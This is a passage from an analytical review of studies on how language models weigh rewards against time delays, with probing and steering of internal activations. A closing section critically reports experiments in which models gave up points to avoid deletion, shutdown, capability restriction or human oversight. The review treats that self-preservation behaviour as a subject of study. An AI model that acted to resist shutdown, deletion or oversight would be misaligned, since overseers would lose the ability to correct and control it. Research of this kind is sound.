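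The choice of models could explain much of the disagreement. If Qwen3-4B had answered the $1,000 questions as irregularly as it answered the smaller ones, Mazeika and colleagues would probably have excluded it, and with it the kind of behaviour that the other study reported as its main finding. GPT-4o also scores much higher on general tests than the small Qwen3 and Olmo models, and Mazeika and colleagues found cleaner hyperbolas in more capable models. Size is not the whole explanation, though, because the clearest surface came from a model with 8 billion parameters in a study that also included one with 70 billion.

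The prompts are a less likely cause, because *Sparks of Rationality* told models to weigh the payoff against the wait, which should have made their choices more orderly. Some of the models it tested also had trouble with other kinds of question. In a choice between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, the version of Olmo 3 without reasoning chose mostly by the order in which the options were listed. In gambles with losses, several models without reasoning appeared more willing to accept a bet when the possible loss was larger. Failures like these suggest that small models often lose track of the question, whether or not it involves time.

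The questions may have made some surfaces look worse than they should. An agent that discounts at 5% a year, close to the rates *EconEvals* found in newer models, would wait on every question in *Sparks of Rationality* except possibly $54 today against $55 in 180 days. Its surface would be almost flat, so a few stray answers would decide which way the 50% line sloped. The amounts suit people, who often turn down a 20% premium for waiting a few weeks, but measuring a very patient model's discount rate requires premiums of 1% or 2%. Patience is unlikely to explain Qwen3-4B's result, however, because a model that almost always waited would have no clear 50% line within the range of the questions.

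## Thirty models given a deadline, and one examined from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues combined choice experiments with measurements of what happens inside a model. They gave a discounting questionnaire to Qwen3-4B, the small open model whose choice surface sloped the wrong way in *Sparks of Rationality*, and to the larger Qwen3-8B. They also gave 30 models an investment question with a deadline. They took the internal measurements on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (Instruct-2507), a close relative of Qwen3-4B that never writes out its reasoning before it answers. The questionnaire results don't cover Instruct-2507, and the deadline test shows that it can behave very differently from Qwen3-4B.

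### What 27 questions can measure

The questionnaire comes from a 1999 study of heroin addiction by Kris Kirby, Nancy Petry and Warren Bickel. Each of its 27 items offers a sum today or a larger one after a delay of one week to about six months. A hyperbolic discounter values the two options equally at one value of k, which is the extra reward (as a share of the sooner sum) divided by the delay in days. For $31 today or $85 in 7 days, that value is (85/31 − 1)/7 = 0.249, so anyone with a lower k waits. For $54 today or $55 in 117 days, it is 0.00016, so only an extremely patient person waits. The items form nine groups of three.

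| k at which the options are equal | Delay | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00016 | 117–186 days | 2–3% |
| 0.0004 | 157–179 days | 6–7% |
| 0.001 | 111–136 days | 11–14% |
| 0.0025 | 80–91 days | 20–23% |
| 0.006 | 53–62 days | 32–38% |
| 0.016 | 29–30 days | 46–48% |
| 0.041 | 19–21 days | 79–85% |
| 0.10 | 13–14 days | 133–142% |
| 0.25 | 7 days | 173–175% |

To score a respondent, an analyst tries a range of values for k, counts how many of the 27 answers each value predicts, and keeps the one that predicts the most. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report these results for models that answered in a single word:

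| Respondent | k | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| A Claude model and a Gemini model | 0.0016 | 93% |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 96% |
| People addicted to heroin | 0.025 | 94% |

All the models' rates are below 0.005, much lower than people's. A payment of $100 in a year is worth $63 today at k = 0.0016 and $17 at k = 0.013.

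However, the questionnaire is a poor way to detect rules, because its longer delays mostly come with smaller extra rewards. An agent that never waits more than 100 days chooses the later reward in the 18 items with delays of up to 91 days and the sooner reward in the other nine. All 27 answers fit k = 0.0016, the same value that Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini received. An agent that waits for any extra reward of 15% or more, however long the delay, gives the same 27 answers. The 60-day agent from the earlier examples would get a k of about 0.01, and 26 of its 27 answers (96%) would fit, making it as consistent as the people who did not use drugs. Neither a low k nor a high consistency score is therefore evidence that the models were discounting, though they may not have followed any of these rules either.

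### Letting the later sum vary

Rios-Sialer and colleagues removed the link between delay and reward by using the switch-point search described earlier, which could raise the later sum to 20 times the sooner one. Qwen3-4B switched its choice on 26 of the 27 items. The median k at the switch was 0.018, seven times the questionnaire estimate for the same model and prompt, and higher than the human figure of 0.013. On one item k was 0.657, a rate at which a discounter would refuse every later reward on the questionnaire. Qwen3-4B therefore looks more patient than people under the standard scoring but less patient under the search.

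The researchers also take the sharp flips, where a change of $1 could reverse an answer, as a sign that the model lacks a coherent preference. But they always used the model's most probable answer, and a perfectly consistent discounter would also flip at an exact dollar amount. The wide spread of k across items is much better evidence of incoherence.

They repeated the search with prompts that asked for brief reasoning before the answer. They also gave the models two characters to play, an adult with a stable job and average finances, and a heroin user in treatment. The table shows how many of the 27 items had a switch point, with the median k for those items in brackets.

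| Model and character | Answer only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, employed adult | 26 (0.018) | 10 (0.037) |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin user | 24 (0.033) | 3 (0.117) |
| Qwen3-8B, employed adult | 8 (0.057) | 12 (0.046) |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin user | 9 (0.002) | 13 (0.012) |

Reasoning shifted Qwen3-4B's choices toward the sooner payment. Answering as the employed adult, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, on the grounds that immediate access to money is useful. When the later sum was $85, its reasoning also included inflation, which could hardly matter over seven days.

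Qwen3-8B became very patient when it reasoned as the heroin user, choosing to wait on 22 of the 27 original items. It explained that waiting might help its recovery. Kirby and colleagues had found that people with heroin addiction were less patient than others, so the model was probably drawing on writing about recovery rather than on how people with heroin addiction actually choose. It also preferred $54 in 117 days to $54 today, which no positive discount rate can produce.

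The contrast between the two models is weaker for the employed adult. Qwen3-8B had more switch points with reasoning, but that isn't the same as more patience, and its median k changed little. A missing switch point can mean that a model never waits or that it always does, though Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret it as extreme impatience. When Qwen3-8B gave only an answer, it had no switch point on 19 items. Its questionnaire score implies that it had agreed to wait on at least 16 of the original 27, so at least eight of those 19 were items on which it had waited, and impatience cannot explain their missing switch points.

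It is also unclear whether the reasoning produced the answers. As the heroin user, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today to $280 in 19 days, then answered "later". Offered $47 today or $924 in 160 days, it argued for taking the money now and answered "now". When the later amount was $925, it made nearly the same argument but answered "later".

### A deadline that only one option can meet

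In the deadline test, the right answer often doesn't depend on patience. A typical prompt casts the model as the head of a household and offers either $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. The model must choose the option with the greatest benefit for a stated time horizon, such as two years. Only the $20,000 arrives within two years, or within any horizon from one to five years, so a patient agent and an impatient one should both take it.

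With a deadline of ten years or more, both sums arrive in time, and the later one is at least five times as large. With a deadline of one or three months, neither arrives in time, so there is no right answer. The researchers combined ten conditions (nine deadlines and no deadline) with the three larger sums, two styles of label, both orders and eight framings, making 960 prompts per model, 96 for each condition. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

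| Deadline | Pays in time | Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Neither | 34% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | Early option | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | Early option | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | Early option | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | Early option | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 years | Both | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
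| 50 years | Both | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Between one and five years, Instruct-2507 chose money that would arrive too late 47% to 53% of the time, because it usually took whichever option was listed first. Each pair of options appeared in both orders, so most pairs contributed one early choice and one late choice. The model chose the same option in both orders in only 6% of pairs at one year, none at two years and 6% at five years, whereas a model that guessed would do so about half the time. Raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference.

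The same model was right every time when the deadline was exactly six months or ten years. Those are also the dates in the two options, so it may simply have matched the deadline to an option. With no deadline, it chose the ten-year option 96% of the time, and in 92% of pairs it gave the same answer when the order of the options was swapped. A researcher who ran only that condition would have found a stable preference for the larger, later sum.

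Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning switched off, gave a smoother curve and more wrong answers. The share of its choices that went to the later option rose steadily from 14% at six months to 92% at five years, which could be mistaken for a gradual weighing of time. These answers could be defended on the grounds that the right to receive $500,000 in eight years is worth about $338,000 after two, at 5% interest, if the household can sell it or borrow against it. The prompt doesn't exclude this reading, but the reading can't explain why Instruct-2507's answers depended on the order of the options.

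Most of the small open models also failed, getting fewer than half their answers right for deadlines of one to five years. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 scored between 95% and 100%.

### How the smaller Claude models passed

Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a rule that selects the early option for any deadline under ten years and the later option otherwise. These models chose the later option 0% to 3% of the time when the deadline was under ten years and 99% of the time when it was ten years, but correct reasoning would produce the same jump.

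With deadlines of 20 and 50 years, both sums still arrive in time, so the right answer is the same as at ten years. Opus 4.7 continued to choose the later option in either order, but the answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to depend on the order of the options. With no deadline, Sonnet showed the same kind of position bias described earlier for Haiku, choosing the later option 94% of the time when it was listed second and 17% when it was listed first.

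If the longest deadline had been ten years, Haiku and Sonnet would have appeared to reason well about deadlines. A test with longer deadlines could also have missed the problem if it presented the options in only one order, because a model that chooses by position gets the right answer in one of the two orders.

However, a ten-year cut-off cannot be the whole explanation, because it also predicts the later option at 20 and 50 years. Perhaps the smaller models correctly ruled out any payment that would arrive too late, and chose by position when both would arrive in time. This would explain their high scores from one to five years and their position effects at 20 and 50 years. It would explain the stable answers at ten years only if the exact match between the deadline and the payment date also led the models to choose the later option.

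Another simple rule, picking the option whose date is closest to the deadline, passes the test. It selects the early option for deadlines of one, two and five years and the later option for deadlines of ten years or more. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that their payment dates cannot separate this rule from correct reasoning. Changing the dates would separate the two. In the table below, the early option is always $20,000 in six months.

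| How the agent decides | 5-year deadline, later sum in 10 years | 20-year deadline, later sum in 10 years | 8-year deadline, later sum in 10 years | 5-year deadline, later sum in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the largest sum that arrives in time | Early | Later | Early | Later |
| Takes the later sum only if the deadline is 10 years or more | Early | Later | Early | Early |
| Takes the option dated closest to the deadline | Early | Later | Later | Later |
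| Rules out late payments, then goes by position | Early | Depends on order | Early | Depends on order |

The original test included the first two columns, which distinguish only the agent in the last row from the others. Opus 4.7's answers therefore fit any of the first three rows.

Even a perfect score would be little evidence of time preference, since it shows only that a model can apply a stated limit. The best evidence that a model weighed the amount against the delay came from GPT-5.4 when there was no deadline. It chose the ten-year option 62.5% of the time when the later sum was $100,000 and every time when it was larger. Waiting for the $100,000 pays about 18.5% a year, so a model that discounts at close to that rate would be nearly indifferent. But a model that waits only for at least ten times the money would also treat $100,000 and $300,000 differently. Because the payment dates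 never changed, the test can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have accepted less for a shorter wait.

### Reading a signal inside the model

Several explanations can fit the same behaviour, which is one reason to look inside a model. Instruct-2507 processes a prompt in 36 layers. It keeps a list of 2,560 numbers for each token, and every layer adjusts these numbers by adding to them. Within each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the information already at that token.

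A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from these numbers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 300 pairs of short texts that contrasted short-term and long-term thinking without mentioning time, such as "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and "Culture-building and capability development". They joined each text to its question, ran the combined text through the model and read the numbers at the original text's last token. They then trained one probe per layer to tell the two kinds of text apart.

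At layer 26, the probe correctly classified 119 of the 120 texts held back for testing (99.2%). Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, so this accuracy doesn't come just from having many numbers to work with. The layer-26 probe also scored above 95% on texts that did mention time, such as "this quarter" and "20 years". However, accuracy was already about 80% at the first layer, where the numbers mostly reflect individual words, so vocabulary accounts for much of the signal.

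The labels described the texts, and the model hadn't made any choice between them. A model that always took the short-term option could represent the difference just as clearly. An agent that discounts and an agent with a delay cut-off both need to represent how far away an outcome is.

The researchers also tracked how the numbers change just before the model answers an investment question. At the end of the user's message, the deadlines lie roughly in order, from seconds to centuries. A few tokens later, where the model's reply begins, the numbers separate by the option the model is about to pick. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this as a time horizon turning into a preference. But in the deadline test, which used similar prompts, many of the model's picks depended on the options' positions, so numbers that predict the pick could reflect a decision made for any reason. The researchers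 present these patterns as descriptive and did not test them statistically.

### Copying activity from one run to another

A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Activation patching tests this by changing the model's internal activations. In one pair of prompts, the options were $20,000 in six months and $500,000 in ten years. Instruct-2507 chose the $20,000 with an eight-month deadline and the $500,000 with no deadline. The researchers recorded one component's output in one run, substituted it for that component's output in the other run, and measured how far the answer moved.

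They scored the movement from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch to the other run's answer). Suppose the early option's logit is 4 points higher than the later option's with the deadline and 4 points lower without it. If an inserted output changes the difference in the deadline run from +4 to −0.5, it has covered 4.5 of the 8 points between the runs, for a score of 0.56.

Attention in layer 24 had the highest average score across 71 pairs of prompts when the researchers used it to disrupt the original answer. Attention in layer 21 came next at about 0.31, followed by the feed-forward networks in layers 35 (0.27) and 31 (0.24). A method that needs less computation, because it estimates these effects from gradients instead of making each replacement, also identified layer 24 as important, but it gave no single component more than about 1% of the credit.

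Patching gives causal evidence, but in most of these pairs the stated deadline could explain the effect. Both prompts had a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and one prompt did in another four. Copying activity between such runs can change the answer by carrying over the eight-month deadline, without affecting how the model values time. Only ten pairs had no deadline in either prompt. In those, the feed-forward networks had little effect, and the effect of attention was concentrated in layers 21 and 22. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward networks mainly process the stated deadline.

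Layer 24 also mattered in a task with no options to choose between. The model had to say whether a goal, such as cooking dinner for the family or becoming a top chef, was short-term or long-term. Across 160 pairs of such prompts, attention in layer 24 again had a larger effect than attention in any other layer except the first. The researchers accept that this layer might represent time or only be where the model decides on an answer. The surrounding layers also carry unrelated information. A probe there could predict with about 95% accuracy whether a chain of arithmetic contained an error.

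The pattern may also be harder to find in larger models. In nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, attention had its greatest effect about two-thirds of the way through the layers. But the share of the answer that a single layer's attention could restore fell from around 0.9 in the smallest models to between 0.18 and 0.30 in those with 4 billion parameters or more. Outside researchers can't run this kind of experiment on the closed commercial models that passed the deadline test, so the internal evidence comes from a model that failed it.

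### Pushing the signal

Steering changes a model's internal numbers in a chosen direction while it runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues averaged these numbers at layer 26 for the long-term texts and subtracted the average for the short-term texts. They scaled the difference to a length of 1 to get a steering vector, multiplied it by a strength and added the result at every token. The unscaled difference had a length of about 30, so a strength of 50 shifts the numbers by about 1.7 times the distance between the two averages.

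They measured the effect on 20 new pairs of short-term and long-term answers by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in each. Without steering, the average token of the long-term answers was 1.2 times as probable as that of the short-term ones. With steering at strength 50 at layer 22, it was 4 times as probable, an increase by a factor of 3.4. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and much less well at layer 26, even though the probe had been most accurate there.

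The vector also changed the model's answers to 13 open questions, such as what a team with a major organisational problem should focus on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from −10 for short-term to +10 for long-term. At layer 19 and a strength of 50, applying the vector in one direction raised the score by 2.3, and applying it in the other lowered it by 5.7. At a strength of 60, the model's text became incoherent. Claude was instructed to look for words about time, so a change in vocabulary would have been enough to move the score. The researchers did not check Claude's scores against human ratings.

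These results show that the model has a direction that makes long-term language more or less likely. Whether it represents a time preference depends on how steering affects choices between dated sums, which the steering evaluation didn't include. Such choices could distinguish a change in discounting from a change in a rule. Suppose steering halves the k of the discounter from the earlier examples, from 0.01 to 0.005. Instead of taking $50 today, it will now wait up to 120 days for $80 (previously 60) and up to 400 days for $150 (previously 200). If steering moves the 60-day agent's cut-off to 90 days, that agent will wait up to 90 days for either reward. Both agents become more patient, so any general score of long-term orientation would rise for both.

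Steering would also be more persuasive if it fixed the failures in the deadline test. Instruct-2507 represents the deadlines in order but still picks the first option when the deadline is two years. Steering it towards short-term answers might raise its score at two years, but if that also made it reject the larger sum at 20 years, steering would only have changed which option the model favours. If one steering setting improved its answers at both deadlines, that would suggest the model had started to use the deadline.

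### Vectors built from choices

The source of the vector matters too. Rios-Sialer and colleagues built theirs from texts that another model had written to sound short-term or long-term. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) built theirs from the model's own behaviour. They estimated its risk preferences from a long series of choices and looked for the internal direction that matched the estimates. The vector changed the model's risky choices, as well as how it perceived risks and wrote about them. A vector for time built this way, from choices in which both amount and delay vary, would more plausibly represent a time preference. A Federal Reserve paper on job search, covered in a later section, also uses steering.

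Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, measured discount rates while steering models along a direction for risk. They tested several models on gambles, on choices between sooner and later rewards, and on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another. They trained a probe using prompts that led to cautious or risk-seeking answers, and found a single direction that ordered the models' lottery choices. Steering a model towards risk-seeking lowered its implied discount rate, while steering towards caution raised it. This is the reverse of the pattern they note in people, among whom more cautious individuals tend to be more patient. The same steering had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models split money, and the effect varied between models.

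This experiment measures discount rates, so it comes closer to testing time preference than the scores for long-term language do. Leng and Nguyen conclude that the direction for risk also governs time preferences. But a discount rate calculated from choices can change even if the agent's attitude to delay doesn't, because a later payment may never arrive. Suppose an agent doesn't mind waiting but believes that $80 promised in 100 days has a 30% chance of falling through. If the agent is neutral about risk, it values the offer at $56, which an analyst would interpret as a discount rate of k = 0.004. If it dislikes risk and values money by its square root, the same offer is worth about $39, which implies k = 0.010. Disliking risk more than doubles the agent's implied discount rate and leads it to take $50 today instead of the later payment, even though it still doesn't mind waiting. Repeating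 the steering with prompts that describe the later payment as guaranteed would show how much of the effect depends on doubt about receiving it.

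## Points against shutdown or restrictions: thresholds in choices about the model itself

The money in these experiments made no difference to the model that was choosing. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether models would give up points in a game to avoid being shut down, deleted or restricted, which are consequences a model could in principle have a stake in. The experiment does not involve delayed rewards, but it raises the same problem as the 60-day agent. Some models changed their answer abruptly at one level of threat, and the researchers had to decide whether that counted as a preference.

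Keeling, Street and colleagues introduced the game in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), adapting it from research on animals. They told nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points, then added that choosing 3 would bring "pain" or that choosing 2 would bring "pleasure". Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each gave up the extra point in at least one version of the game once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided pain at every intensity. Some answers suggested that models had misread the scale. Command R+, for example, gave up the point to avoid "extremely intense" pain but not "excruciating" pain.

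### Six consequences and eleven levels

Mikaelson and colleagues replaced pain and pleasure with more concrete consequences, partly to avoid such misreadings.

| Consequence | Comes with | Meaning of level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the model's weights | 3 points | Certain deletion |
| Shutdown | 3 points | Longest shutdown imaginable |
| Human oversight | 3 points | Longest oversight imaginable |
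| Loss of recent capabilities, such as web search | 3 points | "Longest shutdown imaginable" |
| Less computing power (GPU reduction) | 3 points | Worst reduction imaginable |
| Free time | 2 points | Longest block of time |

Eight models received each question 50 times at every level from 0 to 10, each time in a new conversation. None of the consequences happened. Several of the scales measure time, but a longer shutdown doesn't start any later, so avoiding it is not evidence about discounting.

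Level 0 is a control because a model gains nothing by refusing the third point when there is no chance of deletion and no shutdown. A refusal at this level suggests that the model is reacting to the words in the prompt.

For each model and consequence, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × level

Here p is the probability of taking 3 points, and the switch point is −b₀/b₁. For GPT-4o and deletion, b₁ was −0.95 and the switch point was 3.89, so the fitted probability of taking 3 points falls from 98% at level 0 to 2% at level 8.

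The researchers also sorted the results into four classes. An adaptive trade-off needs a significant slope, a large effect and a smooth change that never reverses direction. A threshold-based trade-off also needs a significant slope and no reversals, but allows a sudden jump and a smaller effect. A weak trade-off has a significant slope but fails one of the other conditions, and everything else counts as no trade-off. The researchers call the adaptive and threshold-based classes coherent.

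| Model | Significant slopes | Switch point from 0 to 10 | Adaptive or threshold | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

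Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 23 had a significant slope, five were coherent and 26 showed no trade-off. The paper reports 15 significant combinations with a switch point in range, but its table of coefficients contains 16. The abstract reports eight models and a coherent share of 10.4%, whereas the introduction reports seven models and 8.3%. The results tables support the abstract, since they list eight models and five coherent combinations.

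### What the classes reward

Claude Opus 4.1 took the third point when deletion was impossible and never took it at level 1 or above. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took it up to level 4 and never took it at level 5 or above. Because each model switched completely from one level to the next, a pattern called separation, neither regression slope has a finite estimate. Mikaelson and colleagues recorded p = 0 whenever separation made their software return an error. In a later run, Sonnet switched just as completely between levels 3 and 4, but they reported p = 0.998. They still classed that result as threshold-based, although the class requires p below 0.05. Neither p-value measures how strong the evidence is. Keeling and colleagues also found separation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and left that case off their regression plot.

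The Opus result also shows how a slope can mislead. The model responded to whether deletion was possible, but not to how likely it was. All 500 answers at levels other than 0 were identical, so the slope depends entirely on including level 0.

The measure of effect size has a similar weakness. It compares the average share of choices at levels 0 to 5 with the average at levels 6 to 10, then divides the difference by how much the shares vary within each half. A clean drop from 100% to 0% scores 0.58 if it falls between levels 0 and 1, and 2.89 if it falls between levels 4 and 5. If it falls between levels 5 and 6, neither half varies, so the score is infinite. A drop from 100% to 98% between levels 0 and 1 also scores 0.58, because shrinking the change shrinks the variation by the same proportion. The cut-off for the threshold class is 0.5, so the effect size alone would not exclude that 2-point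 drop.

Three of the 23 significant combinations fail the level-0 control. GPT-4o had negative switch points for shutdown and free time, and Claude 3 Opus had one for free time, so their fitted curves predict that they refuse the third point more than half the time at level 0. For shutdown, GPT-4o's curve predicts only about a 10% chance of taking the point when the prompt specifies no shutdown. The model may have reacted to the word "shutdown" or misunderstood the scale. Its answers still changed with the level, but they are not evidence of a sensible trade.

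By contrast, an agent that weighs the options with some noise can easily miss the higher classes. Suppose an agent has a slope of −0.4 and a switch point of 5, so that it takes the third point 88% of the time at level 0 and 12% at level 10. With 50 answers per level, each of the ten steps has roughly a 14% to 20% chance of showing a rise instead of a fall, so one or two reversals will occur on average. A single reversal makes the pattern "unstable", which limits the agent to the weak class or lower. The researchers labelled 22 of the 48 combinations unstable and take this as a sign that models lack unified preferences, but some of those reversals are probably sampling noise. An agent with a strict cut-off and no noise passes easily, as long as the cut-off falls within the scale.

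Some reversals are probably not noise, though. *Incoherent Values?*, which tested newer models, improved one option step by step while keeping the alternative fixed. Models ranked the steps correctly 97.3% of the time when comparing them with each other. But when they chose between each step and the fixed alternative, their choices moved consistently in the right direction only 59.5% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and 80% in its two settings, while GPT-5.4 scored 41% and 59%. Models can evidently rank outcomes correctly without using that ranking consistently in other choices. The test is strict about small reversals, so chance may explain part of the shortfall.

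The only adaptive result, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a separate problem. The capability-restriction prompt that produced it describes the restriction but defines its scale in terms of shutdown time. The smooth curve shows that Gemini responded to the number, but not whether it was responding to the restriction or to shutdown.

### Telling the model that the game is ending

A model might avoid deletion only because it expects to earn more points later. Mikaelson and colleagues call this the instrumental hypothesis and tested it by adding a sentence to tell models that this was the final round. If the hypothesis is right, models should then become more willing to accept shutdown, deletion and severe restrictions, because they have no future points to protect. Oversight should matter little with or without that sentence, since it does not stop a model from earning points.

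The prediction assumes that a model cares only about its total score and expects to earn V points in later rounds if it survives. Taking 3 points instead of 2 gains one point but adds a probability q of deletion, which would lose the model V points. The model should therefore take the 3 when qV is less than 1. In the final round V is zero, so it should take the 3 whatever the value of q.

The researchers collected ten answers per level from the six models that were still available. The table shows the switch points in the original and final-round versions. A higher number means the model tolerated more of the consequence.

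| Model | Deletion | Shutdown | Capability restriction | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.89 → 2.56 | Below 0 in both | 6.30 → 8.99 | 7.34 → 3.82 |
| GPT-5 | 4.14 → 7.76 | 12.32 → 13.75 | 15.97 → 20.10 | No clear effect |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.50 → 0.47 | No effect | No effect | No clear effect |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.50 → 3.50 | 2.99 → 0.87 | 4.58 → 2.90 | 3.83 → 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.05 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.86 | 5.15 → 6.57 | 8.45 → 8.57 |

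GPT-3.5 Turbo, the sixth model, showed no significant effect in either version.

Mikaelson and colleagues call the results paradoxical because some models gave up points more readily when they supposedly had nothing left to protect. Sonnet became less tolerant of all four consequences in the table. GPT-4o became much less tolerant of oversight, which doesn't threaten its score. Gemini changed little, which the researchers interpret as a sign of stable values.

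The researchers found partial support for the hypothesis in GPT-5, whose slope for capability restriction was no longer significant. This is weak evidence because standard errors are about 2.2 times larger with ten answers per level than with 50. Even if the slope had not changed, its p-value would have been about 0.06 in the smaller sample. GPT-5's deletion result is more persuasive. The switch point rose from 4.14 to 7.76, as the hypothesis predicts, although the researchers emphasise that deletion still had a significant effect.

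The comparison's main weakness is that the original prompt never mentions rounds. The researchers describe it as implicitly having several, but a model could reasonably assume it was making a single choice. If Gemini assumed that, the added sentence gave it no new information and its answers should not have changed. The word "FINAL", in capitals, could also make a prompt about deletion more alarming. A version with a sentence about further rounds would have provided a proper comparison, and one with a neutral extra sentence would have shown how much any added text changes the answers.

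The experiment varies how much a model has to gain by continuing, but it does not measure a discount rate. In its original answers, Sonnet accepted a 40% chance of deletion and refused a 50% chance, so if it cared only about points, V was between 2 and 2.5. One further round worth 3 points would give that value if the model discounted it to between 67% and 83% of its worth. An endless series of safe rounds would also give that value if each round counted for 40% to 45% as much as the one before. A model that expected no further rounds but disliked deletion as much as losing 2 to 2.5 points would give the same answers. To measure a discount rate, the experiment would need to state when the next round takes place, for example tomorrow or in a year, and check whether the switch point moves.

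### Can a threshold express a preference?

Mikaelson and colleagues count threshold-based behaviour as coherent, which gives them five coherent combinations out of 48. If thresholds are excluded, only Gemini's capability-restriction result remains. Their paper supports either count, since it also attributes Opus 4.1's response to deletion to a specialised safety mechanism rather than an integrated set of preferences.

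A good reason to count thresholds is that the game allows only all-or-nothing choices, so an agent that weighs the options without noise will switch abruptly, as the invented discounter did. *IncentRL* (2026) gives a worked example. One action earns a reward of 1 minus a penalty of β log 4, where β is the weight on the penalty, and the other earns nothing and has no penalty. The best choice flips at β ≈ 0.72, even though the agent weighs reward against penalty throughout. Requiring a gradual switch would therefore count against the most consistent agents.

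Even an agent that refuses all trade-offs can have a preference in the formal sense, because economists also accept lexicographic preferences. *Lexicographic Preferences over Random Availability Functions* (2025) derives such preferences from axioms, including one called non-compensation, under which it matters which features an option is better on, but not by how much. Opus 4.1 may rank avoiding deletion above any number of points.

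The opposing argument is that a rule can produce the same switch without giving the consequence any value. A lexicographic semiorder, which *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) states as a formula, decides by one feature only if the options differ on it by more than a set amount. Suppose an agent chooses the option with the lower deletion risk if the risks differ by more than 20 percentage points, and otherwise chooses the option with more points. It prefers 2 points with a 15% risk to 1 point with no risk, and 3 points with a 30% risk to 2 points with a 15% risk. But it also prefers 1 point with no risk to 3 points with a 30% risk, because those risks differ by 30 percentage points. These choices form a circle, so no ranking of the three options can explain them.

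A fixed cut-off on the risk itself avoids such circles, but it still fits poorly with caring about deletion. An agent that refuses risks of 50% or more and ignores smaller ones treats a 49% chance of deletion as no worse than none. Safety training could produce a cut-off like this, or teach the model to refuse when it sees particular words, even if the model has no view on how bad deletion would be.

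The original game cannot settle the disagreement because the points never change. Small changes to it could.

| Agent | 3 points with risk, or 2 without | 4 points with risk, or 2 without | 3 points with a 40% risk, or 3 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs deletion as a loss of 2.25 points | Accepts up to 40% | Accepts up to 80% | Avoids the risk |
| Refuses risks of 50% or more, ignores smaller ones | Accepts up to 40% | Accepts up to 40% | Has no preference |
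| Refuses any risk of deletion | Accepts only 0% | Accepts only 0% | Avoids the risk |

Sonnet's original answers fit either of the first two agents. Opus 4.1's answers fit the third, but they also fit an agent that counts deletion as a loss of more than ten points. Only a much larger reward would distinguish those two. As with the discounter and the 60-day agent, the agents can be told apart by whether the threshold moves when the reward changes, not by how sharp it is.

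Thresholds of this kind do move in some choices that models make for other people. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models decide whether a user should accept payments of €0.10 to €1,000 for different amounts of waiting, walking, hunger or electric shock. Most models switched sharply between accepting and refusing, and they usually accepted more inconvenience for a larger payment. GPT-4o required about €5 for an hour's wait, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about €11. But Mixtral refused €1,000 for a shock at half of the user's pain tolerance, which looks more like a fixed prohibition, at least within the range tested.

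Cedro and colleagues also found that models often refused free money when the burden was zero, sometimes explaining that the offer seemed suspicious. Similarly, an offer with no catch may seem strange enough to change the answer at level 0 of the points game. Adding levels between 0 and 1 would show whether the jump there comes from a tiny risk or from the oddness of the offer at level 0.

Models whose choices do not respond to intensity may still represent it. Keeling and colleagues suggested that safety training could hide a graded response behind a blanket refusal. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) examined Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that almost always avoided the painful option, however mild the pain. The researchers could still use probes to read the intensity from the model's internal activity, and shifting that activity along a direction between pain and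 pleasure changed how strongly the model favoured one answer over the other. But the prompts state the intensity in words or numbers, and the researchers tested the probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to. The results show that the information is available inside the model, but not that the model weighs it when choosing.

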